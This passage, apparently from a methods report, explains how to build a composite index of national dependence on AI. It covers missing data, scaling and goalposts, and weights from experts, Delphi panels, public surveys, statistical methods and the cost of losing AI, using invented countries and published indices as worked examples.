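No country has data on all these indicators, and most have only adoption figures. Averaging only the available indicators has the same effect as filling in each missing one with the average of the others. If a country scores 20 and 40 on two indicators and has no data on a third, its average is 30, the same as if it had scored 30 on the third. With unequal weights, the value filled in is the weighted average of the others.

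In the version of the invented example without the use indicator, Country C scored 20 for withdrawal loss and 80 for missing fallback, which gave it an index of 50. If nobody had surveyed its fallbacks, its index would be 20, and C would drop from tied for most dependent to least dependent of the three. This error is likely, because a government that doesn't test its fallbacks probably doesn't collect data on them either.

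A pilot index from 2026, which scores 27 countries on their vulnerability to AI-amplified democratic backsliding, has this problem in a milder form. Its builders didn't want to penalise countries for gaps, so they count an indicator only where a country has data. A country that publishes nothing about its weakest area can therefore score better than it would with complete data. The builders acknowledge this limitation, apply a 30% threshold for missing data and report that the ranking almost always held when they filled the gaps in other ways. One gap also matters little among their 117 indicators, but it would matter much more in an index of dependence with three or four.

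One alternative is to estimate the missing value from similar countries. Estimating withdrawal loss from adoption would be a mistake, however, because it would again treat use as dependence. A more cautious method is to publish a range. If Country C's score for missing fallback could be anywhere from 0 to 100, its index lies between 10 and 60. If comparable countries all score between 40 and 90 on that indicator, the range narrows to 30–55. If the range is too wide to be useful, the country should get no score.

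### Four ways to scale an indicator

Min-max scaling sets the lowest value in the sample to 0 and the highest to 100. In 2025, AI adoption among EU enterprises ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42.0% in Denmark, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The EU average of 20.0% therefore scores 100 × (20.0 − 5.2) / (42.0 − 5.2) = 40.2. This score depends heavily on the two extremes. Without Denmark, Finland's 37.8% would be the maximum and the EU average of 20.0% would score 45.4.

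A z-score gives a value's distance from the sample mean in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the values spread. One extreme country affects it less, but the result has no natural zero or maximum. Ranks are even less sensitive to extremes, but they discard the distances between values. Poland, at 8.4%, is 3.2 percentage points above Romania and 0.1 points below Bulgaria, yet each gap counts as one place.

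The remaining method, fixed goalposts, uses values that the builder sets in advance and keeps from year to year. It is the only one of the four that can track a worldwide rise in dependence. Suppose the withdrawal losses of three countries all double within a year:

| Scale | Losses of 10%, 20% and 30% | A year later: 20%, 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max within each year | 0, 50, 100 | 0, 50, 100 |
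| Z-score within each year | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Rank (1 = most dependent) | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Fixed goalposts of 0% and 100% | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 40, 60 |

The sample-based scales compare countries only with one another, so they don't show a change that all countries share. A score can even fall while the underlying indicator rises. EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises* gives a range from 3.1% to 27.6% for 2024, with an average of 13.5%, which min-max scaling converts to 42.4. A year later the average had risen to 20.0%, but its score had dropped to 40.2 because Denmark's lead had grown.

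Taking the minimum and maximum over all years would preserve the trend, but every new extreme would change the old scores. In the table, the first year's scores would become 0, 20 and 40 once the second year's data arrived. Fixed goalposts are better for an index meant to warn of a gradual change. They work best where the endpoints have a clear meaning. For example, a withdrawal loss of 0% means that nothing would change without AI, and 100% means that the function would stop. If the builder sets the upper goalpost lower and caps scores at 100, the index won't show any rise beyond that goalpost.

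### Linear and logarithmic scales

Some quantities have no upper limit, such as the number of tasks that a country's organisations hand to AI agents. If that number doubles every year, it grows from 1 million to 1,024 million in ten years. With those two values as goalposts, a linear scale gives equal points for equal increases, while a logarithmic scale gives equal points for each doubling:

logarithmic score = 100 × log(value / low goalpost) / log(high goalpost / low goalpost)

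| Year | Tasks (millions) | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.0 | 50 |
| 9 | 512 | 50.0 | 90 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 100 |

The linear score hardly moves for five years and then rises by half the scale in the last year. The logarithmic score rises by ten points every year, which gives earlier warning but makes exponential growth look linear. The choice should depend on how an increase affects people. If going from 1 to 2 million tasks changes a society about as much as going from 512 to 1,024 million, the logarithmic scale is right.

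A logarithmic scale is usually wrong for shares because it treats every doubling as an equal change. An insurer that goes from settling 1% of its claims with AI to settling 2% has barely changed, but one that goes from 50% to 100% has stopped settling any claims by hand.

### Goalposts act as weights

The choice of goalposts also affects how much each indicator counts. In a weighted average with linear scales, one raw unit of an indicator changes the index by:

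weight × 100 / (high goalpost − low goalpost)

Halving the distance between the goalposts doubles the effect of each raw unit, just as doubling the weight would. Moving both goalposts by the same amount doesn't affect the ranking, because it shifts every country's index equally.

Countries B and C tied at 50 when withdrawal loss and missing fallback had equal weights and goalposts of 0% and 100%. Suppose the builder decides that no country will probably lose more than half its output, and lowers the upper goalpost for withdrawal loss to 50%. B's loss of 50% now scores 100 and C's loss of 20% scores 40, while their scores for missing fallback stay at 50 and 80. B's index rises to 75 and C's to 60. The published weights are still equal, but one percentage point of withdrawal loss now offsets two percentage points of missing fallback.

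The builder could restore the old trade-off by cutting the weight on withdrawal loss to one third and raising the weight on missing fallback to two thirds. Both countries would then score 66.7. So a nominal weight has no definite meaning until the goalposts are known. Anyone who asks experts or the public for weights needs to show them the goalposts first or, better, ask how many points of missing fallback are as bad as one point of withdrawal loss.

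## Weights set by judgement: equal weights, experts and the public

Asking how many points of missing fallback are as bad as one point of withdrawal loss is a way of asking for the two indicators' weights, because the ratio of the weights sets the trade-off between them. If withdrawal loss has a weight of 0.6 and missing fallback has 0.4, one extra point of withdrawal loss counts as much as 1.5 extra points of missing fallback. The OECD handbook warns against reading such weights as measures of importance. For example, a minister may consider backups more important than output in general, yet think that losing another 1% of output in an outage is worse than leaving another 1% of essential functions without a backup.

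In the three-country example, A ranks above B when use has more than one third of the weight. People can rank the two by judging whether A's 40 extra points of use outweigh its 20 fewer points of both withdrawal loss and missing fallback, without having to decide how important use is.

If the builder drops use from the index, the weights determine whether B or C ranks as more dependent. B scores 50 whatever the weights, and C scores 80 minus 60 times the weight on withdrawal loss, so B ranks above C when withdrawal loss has more than half the weight.

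### Equal weights

Equal weights are easy to explain, and nobody can suspect the builder of tuning them to favour a country. The best evidence for them comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares ways of combining the same facts into a forecast, for example of students' grades from their test scores and earlier marks. Regression finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes calls weights "improper" if they are chosen by any less exact method, and these include equal and random weights. The table gives the correlation between forecast and outcome, where 1 is a perfect forecast.

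| Forecast | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights beat the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. Regression beat equal weights only for the psychiatric diagnoses, where it had data on 861 patients. Dawes says regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per variable to do better than equal weights, but an index of AI dependence might cover only 30 countries.

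Precise weights matter little here because many different weightings produce similar totals. If X and Y have the same spread and are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. That figure rises to 0.93 if X and Y correlate at 0.5, and falls to 0.50 if they correlate at −0.5.

Dawes's result requires that the variables are not negatively correlated, that they have the same spread, and that a higher value of each predicts a higher outcome whatever the values of the others. The variables in a dependence index could easily be negatively correlated. Across the three invented countries, missing fallback correlates at −0.90 with use and −0.43 with withdrawal loss.

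A deeper problem is that Dawes used equal weights to predict an outcome. He would also use them when nobody can measure the outcome yet, such as how fulfilling an applicant's career will be. But in a formative index, the weights are part of the definition of dependence, so there is no true score for equal weights to approximate.

Dawes also describes a political use of equal weights. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Policymakers told two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, that a bullet should stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on all three criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones, and the city council accepted the bullet that scored best. It was better than the old bullet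 on all three criteria, so it would have ranked above the old one under any weights. Countries B and C, however, each score higher than the other on some measures, so their ranking depends on the weights.

Denver's weights were also less equal than they looked. The risks of injury and of harm to bystanders rose and fell almost perfectly together, so in effect avoiding harm received two thirds of the weight and stopping power one third.

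Splitting an indicator has the same effect. Suppose the builder splits missing fallback into two indicators, one for public services and one for private firms, and each country scores the same on both as it did on the original. Each of the four indicators then has a weight of 0.25, so missing fallback has half the total weight. A's index falls from 50 to 45, B stays at 50, and C rises from 46.7 to 55. C moves from last to first, although nothing about the countries has changed.

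Weighting every indicator equally can tilt an index of AI dependence towards use, because most of the available data describe use. An index with seven indicators of use and one each for withdrawal loss, substitutability and missing fallback would put 70% of its weight on use. The builder can avoid this by giving each dimension an equal share and dividing that share among its indicators, but must still decide what counts as a separate dimension.

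### Asking experts

In budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators, and the builder averages the results. Some builders repeat the exercise until the answers converge. The core team of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* set its weights this way. The method is quick and transparent, but according to the OECD handbook, answers are likely to be inconsistent with more than ten indicators. The handbook recommends experts on the whole subject rather than on single indicators, such as biodiversity experts instead of ornithologists for a biodiversity index.

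The handbook also warns that experts may give an indicator more points because it seems urgent. For example, a panel worried that governments neglect their fallbacks might put more weight on the missing-fallback indicator. The neglect would then count twice, because it already raises countries' scores on that indicator.

The analytic hierarchy process replaces the 100 points with comparisons between pairs of indicators. For each pair, the expert states which indicator is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. The example below includes use as a third indicator, because judgements can be inconsistent only when there are at least three indicators. The expert considers withdrawal loss three times as important as use, missing fallback twice as important as withdrawal loss, and missing fallback four times as important as use. Each cell shows the importance of the row indicator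 relative to the column indicator.

| | Use | Withdrawal loss | Missing fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Withdrawal loss | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Missing fallback | 4 | 2 | 1 |

To get the weights, the builder multiplies the numbers in each row and takes the cube root, which gives 0.44, 1.14 and 2.00. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.12, 0.32 and 0.56. With three indicators, this shortcut gives the same weights as the eigenvector calculation in the handbook. With these weights, C is the most dependent country with a score of 56, ahead of B with 50 and A with 37.

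The expert's answers are slightly inconsistent. If missing fallback is twice as important as withdrawal loss, and withdrawal loss is three times as important as use, then missing fallback should be six times as important as use, not four. To measure the inconsistency, the builder multiplies the matrix by the weights, which returns the same weights multiplied by 3.018, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the answers were perfectly consistent, this eigenvalue would equal the number of indicators, here 3.

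inconsistency ratio = [(largest eigenvalue − number of indicators) / (number of indicators − 1)] / average for random answers

For three indicators, the average for random answers is about 0.58, so the ratio is (0.018 / 2) / 0.58, or about 0.016, which is below the usual limit of 0.1.

If the expert keeps the first two answers but calls use twice as important as missing fallback, the three answers become circular, yet the calculation still produces plausible weights of 0.29, 0.38 and 0.33. Only the consistency ratio of 0.63 reveals the contradiction. This check is the method's main advantage over budget allocation. It can't show that an expert is right, because an expert who answers 1 to everything gets a perfect ratio of 0 and equal weights. The expert still judges importance rather than a trade-off, and may never have seen the goalposts.

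The choice between these methods affects the results. The handbook applies several of them to an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. University education gets 13% of the weight with equal weights, 18% with budget allocation and 25% with the analytic hierarchy process. Under the same three methods, South Korea ranks fifth, fourth and second, while the Netherlands ranks sixth, eighth and eleventh.

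### Delphi rounds and the AI Power Disparity Index

In the Delphi method, experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers circulate a summary and the experts can revise their answers. Kim and colleagues recommend a version of this method for their planned AI Power Disparity Index. A round of open discussion would test the general idea. Later rounds would cover the details and continue until the answers stop changing, and the organisers would report in each summary how much support an idea has.

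Kim and colleagues chose Delphi largely because the experts would differ in power. In an open meeting, civil society representatives might hold back in front of academics and company staff, who seem more expert. Delphi's anonymity reduces that pressure. Recruitment can still introduce bias, because organisers who start from their own contacts tend to find people who agree with them. They would therefore add a second wave of participants through open calls and other channels.

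Kim and colleagues' list of questions for the panel covers actor groups, dimensions of power, indicators, data sources, comparability, audience and responsibility for updates, but not weights. It makes sense to settle comparability first, since they doubt that all dimensions of power can share a scale. For example, there may be no sensible way to measure a company's stock of data against a government's ability to pass laws. If the dimensions turn out to be comparable, someone will still have to set the weights.

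Delphi could also help with that, as long as those running it don't mistake stable answers for agreement. Answers can stop changing because the panel has settled into two camps, or because people in the minority are tired of explaining their views.

### Who is on the panel

Suppose five economists and five emergency planners weight the two-indicator dependence index. Each economist gives 80 points to withdrawal loss and 20 to missing fallback, and each planner does the reverse. The average weight is 50 points for each indicator, so B and C tie, even though no panel member thinks the two countries are equally dependent. C scores 32 with the economists' weights, which makes B clearly more dependent, but 68 with the planners' weights, which reverses the order.

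If an economist replaces one of the planners, the average weight on withdrawal loss rises to 0.56 and C's index falls to 46.4, so B ranks first. If a planner replaces one of the economists, C's index rises to 53.6 and C ranks first. The choice of a single panel member can therefore decide which country ranks as most dependent, although the published weights would look like the considered view of ten experts.

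This makes it risky to have AI developers on the panel. Their engineers may know better than anyone how long a hospital needs to switch suppliers. But the companies have a stake in the result, even if it isn't obvious which result they would prefer, since a high dependence score could both impress investors and alarm regulators. Anonymity keeps developers from dominating the discussion, but their answers still count towards the average.

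The Denver case suggests a better approach, in which developers, like the ballistics experts, could supply facts such as switching times and likely failures, and other people could decide how much each kind of dependence matters. For the top level of an index, where the weights are political, the OECD handbook says the relevant experts are ordinary voters. If developers help set the weights, the builder should at least publish the results with and without their answers.

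### Asking the public

Opinion polls usually ask how concerned people are about an issue, which again confuses weight with urgency. Stated-preference surveys avoid this problem by having people choose between alternatives and inferring the weights from their choices. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, used this method with about 4,600 Americans and 136 aspects of well-being. Each respondent faced 30 hypothetical choices. For example, one option might rate much higher on health and the other somewhat higher on freedom of choice, with everything else equal. Some choices concerned the respondent's own life, and others were votes on national policy.

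A regression then estimated how strongly each aspect influenced the choices. The ratio of two coefficients gives the rate at which respondents traded one aspect against the other. In the policy votes, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the largest coefficient, 0.39, compared with 0.16 for equality of income. Respondents therefore gave an improvement in that freedom about 2.4 times as much weight as an equally rated improvement in income equality.

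The same approach would suit AI dependence. A survey could describe two countries that are alike except that one would lose 10 points more output without AI and the other has more essential functions without a fallback. Respondents would compare the countries without having to rate the importance of either measure. If they split evenly when the gap in missing fallback is 15 points, then 10 points of withdrawal loss are as bad as 15 points of missing fallback. The weights are then 0.6 for withdrawal loss and 0.4 for missing fallback, C's index is 44, and B ranks as more dependent.

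The survey should state differences in actual units. Benjamin and colleagues used labels such as "slightly higher" to keep their survey simple, so each respondent had to imagine how large the difference was. They would prefer a survey that states changes in each aspect's own units, starting from the respondent's present situation.

Benjamin and colleagues consider people's stated preferences a better basis for weights than expert opinion, but they acknowledge several weaknesses. The choices were hypothetical, and people may have given answers they would like to be true of themselves. For instance, social status came out near the bottom, although much other research suggests that people care about it a lot. A survey about AI would also be limited because few respondents have lived through a long outage.

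The weights also apply only to small changes from present conditions, whereas dependence on AI could grow a great deal. Large changes can still be partly interpreted if people's preferences are convex, meaning roughly that they prefer a balanced mix to an extreme. A fall in a well-being index, however large, then always means that a person is worse off, but a rise may or may not be an improvement. In a dependence index, where high scores are bad, a rise would reliably mean that a person is worse off, while a fall would be ambiguous. This is acceptable for an index meant as a warning.

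Pooling the public's answers hides disagreement, just as averaging experts' points does. The policy weights of liberals and conservatives correlated at only 0.60, partly because of sampling error. Multicriteria mapping keeps such differences visible. According to da Silva Vieira and colleagues, an interviewer asks each participant to give every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion, and to weight the criteria. The results show the range of weights within each group of participants. Participants can also rule out any option that fails a criterion they consider essential.

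Invented results for the dependence index could look like this:

| Group | Weight on withdrawal loss | C's index (B's is always 50) | More dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | 0.55–0.75 | 35–47 | B |
| Trade unions | 0.30–0.45 | 53–62 | C |
| Software suppliers | 0.40–0.60 | 44–56 | Disputed |

If every range lay above 0.5, the groups would agree that B is more dependent, even without agreeing on a weight. Here the groups don't agree, and the table shows who disagrees with whom. The ranges can also feed into simulations that recompute the index many times. However, the interviews take a lot of work and are difficult to repeat across countries and years, so an annual index could probably include new interviews only once every several years.

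### Legitimate weights and documented weights

All of these methods record where a weight came from. A weight is legitimate only if the people who made the judgement also had a good claim to make it and judged the same trade-off that the formula applies.

Budget allocation and the analytic hierarchy process usually fail on both counts, because the builder picks the panel and the panel rates importance. The inconsistency ratio and Delphi's anonymous rounds make the judgements more careful, but they don't give ten specialists the authority to decide how a society should compare lost output with missing backups. Equal weights involve no panel, but they still impose a one-to-one trade-off rate that someone has to defend. They are acceptable as a compromise if the affected parties agree to them, as in Denver, or if other reasonable weights would give the same ranking.

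A stated-preference survey has the best claim to legitimacy, provided the sample is representative and respondents see realistic changes in real units. Benjamin and colleagues' sample was diverse but not representative. Multicriteria mapping can also be legitimate if it includes the groups that would suffer from an outage, but it often yields a range of weights rather than a single one. If two countries swap ranks within that range, the builder should publish both rankings instead of averaging the range into one weight.

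Even a legitimate weight can rest on a mistaken belief. People who think hospitals would cope well without AI will put little weight on the lack of a fallback, and if they are wrong, surveying more people won't correct the error.

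## Weights derived from statistics

A builder who trusts neither panels nor surveys can calculate the weights from the indicators' values. Anyone who applies the same method to the same data will get the same weights, so it is hard to accuse the builder of favouring a country. However, the methods measure different things, and none accounts for how harmful each kind of dependence is.

Suppose a dependence index covers many countries and has three indicators: withdrawal loss in private firms, withdrawal loss in public services, and missing fallback. The builder has converted all three to z-scores, so they have the same spread. The two withdrawal losses correlate at 0.8, and missing fallback correlates with neither.

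### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most from country to country. If w1 and w2 are the weights on the two withdrawal losses and w3 is the weight on missing fallback, the variance of the sum is:

variance = w1² + w2² + w3² + 2 × 0.8 × w1 × w2

The method finds the weights that maximize this variance while their squares add up to 1. Without that condition, larger weights would always produce more variance. Equal weights of 0.58 give a variance of 1.53. The maximum is 1.8, with weights of 0.71, 0.71 and 0. Statisticians call the resulting sum the first principal component, and here it accounts for 60% of the indicators' total variance.

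Missing fallback gets no weight because it doesn't correlate with the other two indicators. That is a poor reason to drop an indicator from a formative index, and missing fallback is the only one of the three that shows whether a country could reverse its dependence.

Weights can even be negative. If missing fallback correlated at −0.1 with both withdrawal losses, the weights would be 0.70, 0.70 and −0.17, and a country that let its fallbacks lapse would appear less dependent. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues applied the method to their ten invented countries, the environmental indicators got negative weights, and the country with the worst environmental record ranked first for sustainable wellbeing.

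The method makes more sense for indicators that should move together, such as several survey questions about the same skill. The Social Progress Index uses it within its components to reduce double counting, according to da Silva Vieira and colleagues. *From Vision to Validation* (Albous and Anouze, 2025) uses it, along with other statistical techniques, to build an index of AI adoption in Gulf governments from a survey of 203 officials. The method probably suits adoption better than dependence, since an office that adopts AI for one task may well adopt it for others.

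Even then, it is hard to explain why an indicator gets the weight it does. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives this as the reason few composite indices use the method. The Product Market Regulation Index used it at first, but its producers later switched to a simpler and more transparent method.

### Latent-variable models and AI capability

A latent-variable model is a reflective model that estimates the hidden quantity behind the indicators. Item response models are a version from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who may have sat different exams.

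The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this to AI. It combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale of general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A computer estimates all of them at once from the published scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

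| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

In this range, a result on ARC-AGI gives more information about an AI model's capability, so it has more influence on the estimate. It gives very little information about much weaker or stronger models, which would score close to 0% or 100%. A benchmark's weight therefore depends on its slope and on which AI model took it, so the statistical model has no fixed list of weights.

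The approach has worked fairly well for capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an earlier version to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, although few models had taken the same tests. Their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in a separate measure, the logarithm of the length of tasks that models can complete. They treated capability as a single number for simplicity and concede that this can't fully capture it.

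A single number can reasonably approximate a model's benchmark scores because they tend to rise together. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks within a category and 0.68 across categories. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks studied and found that the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. A single number still loses some information. When Zhu left out each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the rest, three factors worked better than one, at least with the linear methods that fitted best.

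Builders can apply latent-variable models to countries too, as the World Bank does for its Worldwide Governance Indicators, but these models suit dependence poorly because dependence is formative. In the three-indicator example, a latent-variable model would give missing fallback little weight, as it would an uninformative test. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised AI models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. That is acceptable in a measure of general capability, but when it comes to dependence, a government most needs to know about lopsided profiles like Country C's.

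Even if the indicators of dependence rose together, dependence might not be the common cause. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises this problem for AI models, whose scores could rise together because of one underlying ability or because developers work on many separate abilities at once. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Similarly, rich countries might adopt AI early in every sector, and a latent-variable model of dependence could then measure mostly national income.

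### Benefit of the doubt

Benefit of the doubt gives each country the weights that make it look best. The rationale is that governments have different priorities, and a country that still scores badly under its own ideal weights can hardly blame the weights. For each country in turn, a computer solves this linear programme:

maximise: w1 × y1 + w2 × y2 + w3 × y3

subject to: no country scores above 1 with these weights, and no weight is negative

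The y values are the scores of the country under assessment. Higher scores must be better, so for the three fictitious countries the builder first reverses the scale to retained control, which is 100 minus the dependence score. With the original indicators of use, withdrawal loss and missing fallback, A has 10, 70 and 70, B has 50 on each, and C has 60, 80 and 20. The weights below are among the best for each country:

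| Country under assessment | Weights (use / withdrawal loss / missing fallback) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 0 / 0.0143 | **1** | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.01 / 0 / 0.01 | 0.80 | **1** | 0.80 |
| C | 0 / 0.0125 / 0 | 0.88 | 0.63 | **1** |

All three countries score 1, because for each there are some weights under which no other country beats it, so the index can't be used to rank them. C gets a perfect score when fallbacks are given no weight, even though it has fallbacks for only a fifth of its essential functions. In da Silva Vieira and colleagues' comparison, the country with the lowest life expectancy, education and income tied for second place out of ten, because it had the best environmental record.

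Weight restrictions limit this freedom. The builder can set a minimum for each weight, require one weight to be larger than another, or cap an indicator's share of the total score. The table shows what happens if the builder drops use and then adds a restriction:

| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three indicators, no restriction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Use dropped, no restriction | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
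| Use dropped, neither weight more than three times the other | 1 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Once the use indicator is removed, A has more retained control than B on both remaining indicators, so B scores below 1 whatever weights the builder allows. But C drops to 0.93 only because of the restriction on weights. If the builder allowed one weight to be five times the other, C would still score 1.

The restrictions therefore need as much justification as weights would. Some index builders get them from experts. In *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion*, experts set a minimum and a maximum for each weight, and a computer then picks the weights within those limits that separate the cases most clearly. The limits exclude weights that conflict with the concept being measured. But clear separation is a weak reason for choosing among the remaining weights, since two countries may really be about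 equally dependent on AI.

Restricted versions can be useful for comparing places with different priorities. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* combines 16 indicators for 393 municipalities. For an index meant as a warning, benefit of the doubt seems unsuitable because it gives every country the weights that make it look least dependent. With the restriction in the last row of the table, C scores 0.93 under its most favorable weights but only 0.50, relative to A, under its least favorable ones. B scores 0.71 either way. C therefore looks better than B in the first case and worse in the second, but benefit of the doubt reports only the first. Adding a country or year can also change old scores, as with min-max scaling.

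### Effective importance

Whatever method produces the weights, an indicator may influence the results much more or less than its weight suggests. Paruolo and colleagues measure this effective importance with the correlation ratio, a statistic from 1905:

effective importance = variance of the index's expected value given the indicator / variance of the index

An indicator's influence on the index can be measured as the share of the variance in index scores that would disappear, on average, if the indicator were the same everywhere. To estimate this share, a statistician plots the index against the indicator, fits a smooth curve, and divides the variance of the curve's values by the variance of the index. If the curve is a straight line, the result is the squared correlation between the indicator and the index.

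With equal weights on the three standardised indicators, the sum has a variance of 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. Each withdrawal loss has a covariance of 1.8 with the sum, and missing fallback has a covariance of 1. The squared correlations with the sum are therefore 1.8² / 4.6 = 0.70 for each withdrawal loss and 1² / 4.6 = 0.22 for missing fallback. These add up to more than 1 because the two losses are correlated with each other. By this measure, each withdrawal loss is more than three times as important as missing fallback, despite the equal weights.

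Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps in most of the six published indices they examined, including these five:

| Index | Stated weights | Effective importance |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index 2009 | From 11% (school enrolment) to 33% (life expectancy, income) | 0.78 to 0.84 for all four indicators |
| Times Higher Education university ranking 2008 | 20% for staff–student ratio, 10% for recruiters' opinions | 0.21 for staff–student ratio, 0.54 for recruiters' opinions |
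| Index of African Governance 2008 | 20% for each of five parts | 0.76 for rule of law, 0.50 to 0.63 for the others |
| Sustainable Society Index | 29% each for sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world" | About two thirds for use of resources, less than a tenth for "sustainable world" |
| Human Development Index 2010 | 33% for each of three parts | 0.84 to 0.90 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, the indicators correlated so strongly that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, negative correlations between its parts caused the discrepancy. Only the 2010 Human Development Index came close to its stated aim.

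Unequal spreads can have the same effect as correlations. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, which are uncorrelated. If publications have seven times the variance of the others, their effective importance is 0.78, compared with 0.016 for each of the others. Missing fallback could also have little effective importance if almost every country scored between 85 and 95 on it. That wouldn't necessarily be a fault in the index, because an indicator on which all countries score high should raise every country's score, even if it can't explain why one is more dependent than another.

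An indicator's importance can also be high because it is correlated with other indicators. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) separates an indicator's own contribution from the part it shares. It removes the part of the indicator that the others can predict, then tests how well the remainder explains the index. In the three-indicator example, each withdrawal loss has an importance of 0.70, of which only 0.08 is its own contribution, while missing fallback has an importance of 0.22, all of it its own. Missing fallback is therefore the least important of the three by total importance but the most important by own contribution.

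### Reweighting to match intended importance

If the builder wants the indicators to be equally important in effect, it's possible to work backwards from the correlations to the weights. For standardised indicators, Paruolo and colleagues' solution is:

weights = inverse of the correlation matrix × square roots of the intended importances

The builder then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the example, equal importance requires weights of 26% for each withdrawal loss and 47% for missing fallback. Each of the three indicators then has a squared correlation of 0.47 with the index.

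Often no sensible set of weights gives each component its intended importance. Suppose the builder wants withdrawal loss in public services to be half as important as withdrawal loss in private firms. Even if the builder drops public services from the formula, their loss still has 0.8² = 64% of the importance of the firms' loss, because the two correlate at 0.8. Reducing that to half requires a negative weight, so greater losses in public services would lower a country's dependence score. Paruolo and colleagues ran this calculation for five of their six indices, and four of them needed negative weights. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a usable solution, which gave weights of 16% and 41% to the two parts intended to be equally important.

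When there is no exact solution, Becker and colleagues propose using a computer to search for the weights that come closest. Their method also works when the relationship between an indicator and the index is curved. Paruolo and colleagues mention other options, such as publishing each indicator's effective importance beside its weight, or not combining indicators that conflict. Becker and colleagues go further and regard negative correlations as a sign of a conceptual problem. That seems too strict for a formative index, but negative correlations are a good reason to also show the indicators separately.

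In *Purely analytic composites* (May 2026), Beauducel and Kock proposed building the correction into the index from the start. They argue that if a builder has good reasons for the weights, accidental features of the data shouldn't distort them. In their simulation, two of five indicators had twice the weight of the others. Because importance depends on the square of the weight, those two should have had four times the importance. An ordinary weighted sum achieved this only when all the indicators correlated about equally, while the corrected version always did. They suggest using the method for exchange-traded funds, where investors may want each asset to contribute a fixed share of the risk.

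For standardised indicators, their formula gives the same weights as Paruolo and colleagues' solution, apart from scaling, so it can also produce negative weights. A more basic drawback for an index of dependence is that correcting the importance of indicators changes the trade-offs between them. With the corrected weights in the example, one standard deviation of missing fallback counts as much as 1.8 standard deviations of withdrawal loss in private firms. If the correlation between the two withdrawal losses fell from 0.8 to 0.2 the following year, this figure would fall to 1.2, even if a missing fallback were as harmful as before. An investor may accept this in exchange for stable risk shares. A government that has decided how much lost output is as bad as a missing fallback should keep the weights that express that decision and report effective importance as a diagnostic.

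### What the weights are for

Data-driven weights are reproducible only once someone has decided what they should achieve. With the same three indicators, the one for missing fallback gets no weight if the index should capture as much variation as possible, and 47% if all indicators should be equally influential. Under the benefit-of-the-doubt method, its weight can differ by country because each country gets the weights most favorable to it. More data on the three indicators would make the weights more precise but wouldn't show which purpose is right. Weights meant to reflect harm also require data on harm, such as the economic losses when AI fails.

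## Weights taken from the cost of losing AI

Converting every part of the index into the same unit of loss, such as lost output or money, gives the weights a meaning that doesn't depend on who builds the index. The weights are then conversion rates, like the market prices in GDP, and anyone who disputes them has to dispute the theory or measurement behind them. Economists developed most of the conversion methods for other purposes, so applying them to AI dependence takes some adaptation.

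### Sales as weights

Suppose the builder knows the withdrawal loss in each sector and wants one figure for the whole economy. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, supplies the weights. In an efficient economy, a small productivity loss in one sector lowers total output by that loss times the sector's sales divided by GDP:

loss of total output ≈ (sector's sales / GDP) × sector's productivity loss

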